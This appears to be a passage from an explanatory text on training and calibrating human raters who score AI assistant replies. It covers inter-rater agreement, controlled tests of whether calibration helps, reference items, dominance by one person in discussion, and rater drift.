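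On the new remarks, kappa ranged from 0.44 for timeliness to 0.79 for encouragement. These figures are imprecise because there were only 30 remarks. The 95% confidence interval for encouragement runs from 0.46 to 0.91.

The low figure for timeliness may reflect the limited information raters had more than the raters themselves. A timely remark comes during or soon after the action it concerns, but the researchers designed the criteria for a single transcribed line, without video or the surrounding conversation. Raters can't recover that missing context through discussion.

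Even several rounds of calibration may leave raters disagreeing. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had two education experts rate how well people resolved conflicts and managed projects in chats with AI teammates. The experts decided whether each conversation contained enough evidence of a skill and, if so, scored that skill from 1 to 4. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.45 to 0.64. The experts rated people rather than a model's answers, but raters of honest non-answers face similar decisions about what counts as evidence.

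#### Requiring a minimum level of agreement

In *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) required two medical professionals to reach a set level of agreement before judging how ChatGPT explained its diagnoses. Two senior physicians first refined the guidelines on five sample cases, which became worked examples. The medical professionals rated further cases under supervision until their agreement with the physicians and with each other reached a kappa of 0.7. They then evaluated two sets of ChatGPT's output for 92 patient notes.

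Requiring agreement with the physicians is the more useful half of this rule, because it can reveal a misreading that both raters share. Raters could also misread the scale. On some criteria, 1 meant strong agreement that the output was poor, and 5 meant strong disagreement. A rater who reversed this scale would be unlikely to reach 0.7 agreement with the physicians.

#### Discussing disagreements after rating

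Calibration prepares raters for items they haven't seen yet, but researchers can also discuss disagreements after the rating and correct individual labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *AbstentionBench*, a test of whether language models decline to answer when they should. Three of the researchers separately labeled 300 replies as full abstention, partial abstention or no abstention. They then discussed every reply they had disagreed on and settled on a label. They used the final labels to choose and test an automated judge, which was right 88% of the time.

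This method suits a small set of reference labels, such as the scores used in a calibration, but would be too slow for thousands of ratings. It also doesn't show whether the three researchers would agree about the next reply. Their labels recorded only whether a reply abstained, so they don't show whether calibrated raters would find an honest non-answer helpful.

### Testing whether calibration made the difference

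None of these studies shows how much its discussions improved agreement. The voice-agent, durable-skills and surgical studies report agreement after calibration but not before, so a kappa of 0.45 could be a rise from 0.1 or a drop from 0.5. Gao and colleagues required a minimum but did not compare their raters with untrained ones.

Figures from before and after training would help, but raters can also improve through practice alone. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested 85 students and 42 employees before training, just after it and a month later. The student study had four training groups and one group without training. One task was to watch a short film and mark which of 155 events had happened in it. Participants got better at this each time, but the type of training made no difference. Without groups to compare, the researchers might have attributed the improvement to the training.

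Training did help with some of the other rating tasks. Participants who received all the programs combined, including frame-of-reference training, rated an employee's performance of assigned tasks more like the experts did. For "citizenship" behavior, such as supporting colleagues, participants who were employees rated more accurately after the combined training, but students did not improve with any kind of training.

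*Rater training* (2017) reports that earlier studies of frame-of-reference training lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easier to show an improvement. In its own experiment, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. Some of the benefit of calibration may therefore come from scoring many examples, and a team that spends an afternoon discussing only five could miss that benefit.

Training doesn't always have a measurable effect. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then rated trainees' suturing and knot tying, and the training had no significant effect. However, a simple comparison of two groups this small would detect an effect of d = 0.5 only about 40% of the time.

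A company could run a similar test with raters of its handbook assistant. It would randomly divide new raters into two groups, give both groups the same rubric and number of practice replies, and let only one group discuss its scores. Before and after, both groups would score different sets of replies that include honest non-answers. The effect of the discussion is then

effect = (change in the group with discussion) − (change in the group without)

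Suppose raters who take part in a discussion go from scoring 50% of honest non-answers as intended to 85%, while raters who don't go from 50% to 60%. The discussion then accounts for 25 of the 35 percentage points gained, and practice for the other 10. A company with too few raters for two groups could have everyone score two sets of replies before the discussion and one after it. Any improvement between the first two sets would show roughly how much practice contributes.

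### Agreement on the wrong reading

Calibration can also spread a misreading. Suppose four raters discuss the parental-leave reply, and three of them share Ben's reading. Before the discussion, those three score it 1 and Ana scores it 5. Ana then gives in and changes her score to 1. The raters now agree, but their average has fallen from 2 to 1, further from the intended 5.

Designers can guard against this with reference items, which are replies that experts have scored in advance. For the handbook assistant, the experts should know the handbook and the purpose of the rating. Two of them should score each item separately and write down their reasons, because experts can also overlook a rule. If trained raters agree with one another but not with the reference scores, the designers know the discussion went wrong.

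Designers can use reference items to check whether raters follow their reading of a criterion, but not whether that reading is sensible, and different teams may choose different readings. In the Minecraft test, Thakur and colleagues' strict count leaves out the reply that copper horse armor is not a recognized item. Kirichenko and colleagues instruct their automated judge to count a reply as abstaining if it challenges a mistaken assumption in the question, so the Minecraft reply could count under their rule. If each team trained raters on its own rule, the raters within each team could agree perfectly, yet the two teams could give the same reply opposite labels.

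### Trained raters may stop representing users

After calibration, Ben gives the parental-leave reply a 5. Most employees haven't been through his training, and some would still give the reply a 1. If the company uses only calibrated raters, it may not notice that employees are dissatisfied. A language model trained on those ratings would learn the designers' preferences, which users may not share.

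The harm from teaching raters to give particular scores depends on the criterion. Whether the handbook contains a rule is a factual question, so training can bring raters closer to the right answer without harm. But there is no correct answer to how satisfied an employee should be, so raters who have learned to give a particular satisfaction score no longer provide useful evidence about satisfaction. Designers can therefore calibrate raters on accuracy and on how well a reply uses the handbook, and ask untrained people about satisfaction.

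For those questions, the company can ask a separate sample of untrained employees how satisfied they would be with each reply. They should see what an employee normally sees, without the rubric or the reference scores. Suppose trained raters give honest non-answers an average of 4.8 for helpfulness, and untrained employees give them 3.0 for satisfaction. The assistant is then handling gaps in the handbook as intended, but many employees are unhappy with the result. Averaging the two scores would hide both facts. In this case, the company should consider adding rules to the handbook.

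The sample doesn't have to be large to reveal a gap of this size. Even if half of all employees would give a 1 and half a 5, the average rating from 100 of them would be within about 0.4 points of the true figure 95% of the time.

### When one person dominates the discussion

Raters may adopt the view of the most senior or forceful person in the room, whether or not she has the best reasons. If Ana were Ben's manager, he might accept all her views, including her trust in any reply that says there is no rule. Or he might agree with her in the meeting and continue to score as before.

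Several precautions make this less likely. In the voice-agent study, the raters scored the calibration examples without seeing one another's scores, and a moderator joined their discussion. A moderator can also have everyone write down their reasons before the meeting and ask the most junior rater to speak first. Afterwards, raters should score the new examples privately, so that nobody has to contradict a colleague in public.

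The designers can then check whom each rater followed. In the handbook case, Ana was right about the honest non-answer and wrong about the unnecessary refusal. If Ben moves toward her scores on both kinds of reply, he has learned to copy her. If he moves toward them only on honest non-answers, he has probably understood the rule.

Some teams want raters to defer to an authority. Gao and colleagues required raters to agree with senior physicians because they trusted the physicians' medical judgement. This is reasonable if the authority is an expert on the criterion, but a high kappa with a trainer doesn't show that the trainer is right. Trainers should therefore also be able to justify their scores from the handbook or the rubric.

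### When the effects of training fade

A rater who passes the admission test may return to her old reading of the criteria within a month. She may also become stricter or more lenient as she tires or gets used to the assistant's style. The test can't detect these changes because it shows only how she rated on the day she took it.

As a safeguard, designers usually mix reference items into the main rating without telling raters which ones they are. A rater who scores 200 replies might receive ten reference items, half of them non-answers. Someone who normally matches nine out of ten reference scores will miss three or more by chance only about 7% of the time, so three misses are a reason to look at her recent ratings. The designers should compare her errors with the instructions before they retrain her, because a mistake that several raters make may come from a gap in the rubric.

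Designers can mix the assistants' replies and give each rater a different random order so that drift doesn't favor one assistant. Sayyad and colleagues gave each rater a different random order so that tired raters would not all affect the same recordings. A rater who has drifted should repeat the calibration with new examples and rescore the replies she rated since her last successful check.
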